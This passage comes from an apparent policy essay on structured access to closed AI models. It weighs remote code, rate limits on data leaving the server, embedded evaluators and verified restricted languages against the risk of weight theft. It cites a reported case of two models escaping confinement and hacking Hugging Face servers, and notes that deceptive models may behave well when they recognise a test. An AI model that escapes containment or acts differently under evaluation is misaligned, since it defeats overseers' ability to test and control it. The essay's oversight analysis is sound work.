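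They saw work on a model's internals as the main exception. Others suggested that submitted hooks could cover much of this work, since most current methods use only a few simple operations on activations. One commenter reported that NNsight's engineers saw little risk of malicious code for this reason. But the commenter thought that allowing any remote code still gave attackers far more to work with than allowing none, so it might not be worth the risk.

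That doubt is reasonable, and NNsight's later switch to ordinary Python strengthens it. But without remote code, researchers may have to download activations, which uses up the budget much faster. The choice is partly between a small risk that someone breaks out of the sandbox and takes all the weights, and a steady release of information about them. A menu whose calls keep activations on the server avoids much of both problems.

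Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to adopt NNsight's design for secret models. They also require that researchers be able to write any experiment they could run on their own hardware. A company that adopted the design for a secret model would have to drop this requirement, because an experiment with the right hook points could copy the weights.

*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes protecting closed models by limiting how fast data can leave the server. Bau argues that this wouldn't hold back honest researchers, because they can run their calculations on the server and download very little. An attacker would need all the users' combined bandwidth for months or years to copy a very large model, so a careful host would notice.

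Bau's argument works well for an exact copy, but the limit might have to be a hundred times lower to protect equally well against theft of a compressed copy. He also suggests that neutral organisations could host models, so that users don't have to show their work to a competitor. Developers would then have to trust another organisation with their weights.

### Embedded evaluators and developer-run tools

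In a post of 29 September 2026, Apollo Research argued that outside testing is meaningful only if evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. It gave the example of two OpenAI models that escaped confinement during internal testing and hacked into Hugging Face's servers (Toner, 2026). Apollo says that incidents like this arose much earlier in development, so tests of a model's final version could not have caught them.

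A restricted language could help with part of this problem if the developer also offered it for earlier versions of the model, though those versions would have to share one quota. But a language for reading and changing activations wouldn't cover the many things outside the model that an embedded evaluator could examine, such as training records, reports of earlier incidents and how staff use the model.

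Embedded evaluators would also be insiders, with the same opportunities to steal weights as other staff. This risk is smaller if most employees have to use a restricted interface, because an evaluator with equivalent access would use it too and wouldn't need the weights file. Apollo's proposal is therefore compatible with keeping researchers away from weights, as long as the company applies the same restriction to its own staff.

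Apollo Research (2026) pointed out in May that a deceptive model may behave well when it recognises a test, so evaluators need white-box access to check what its good behaviour means. Apollo evaluates models itself, so it would benefit if companies accepted this argument, but its reasons for wanting deep access are still good. It also suggests that an independent evaluator could examine sensitive internals and report only a conclusion. That would keep the published disclosure small, though the evaluator would see much more.

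Working inside a company could make evaluators less independent. One person interviewed for Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." An evaluator who depends on a company for a desk and a login has even more reason to avoid upsetting it. A company can more easily treat outsiders equally when they submit programs through a standard interface, but it can still withdraw their access.

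Shevlane suggested a simpler arrangement in which an outside researcher uploads an analysis tool, and the developer runs it and sends back the results. The developer's engineers could read the tool's code, and the company wouldn't have to design a restricted language first. This arrangement would suit a finished test that an auditor wants to run on each new model.

Having the developer review each request would suit exploratory work much less well, because interpretability researchers often choose the next experiment after seeing the last result. If each review takes one working day, an investigation with 20 rounds lasts four weeks. Some outside evaluators have had less than a week with a new model. Automatic checking would remove most of that delay for experiments within the approved language.

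A developer who reads the tool also learns what it tests for. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have secrets too, such as unpublished test questions. A secure enclave could hide the tool from the developer, but then no engineer could check it before it ran near the weights. The enclave would need an automatic verifier, and the evaluator would have to write the tool in a language that the verifier can check.
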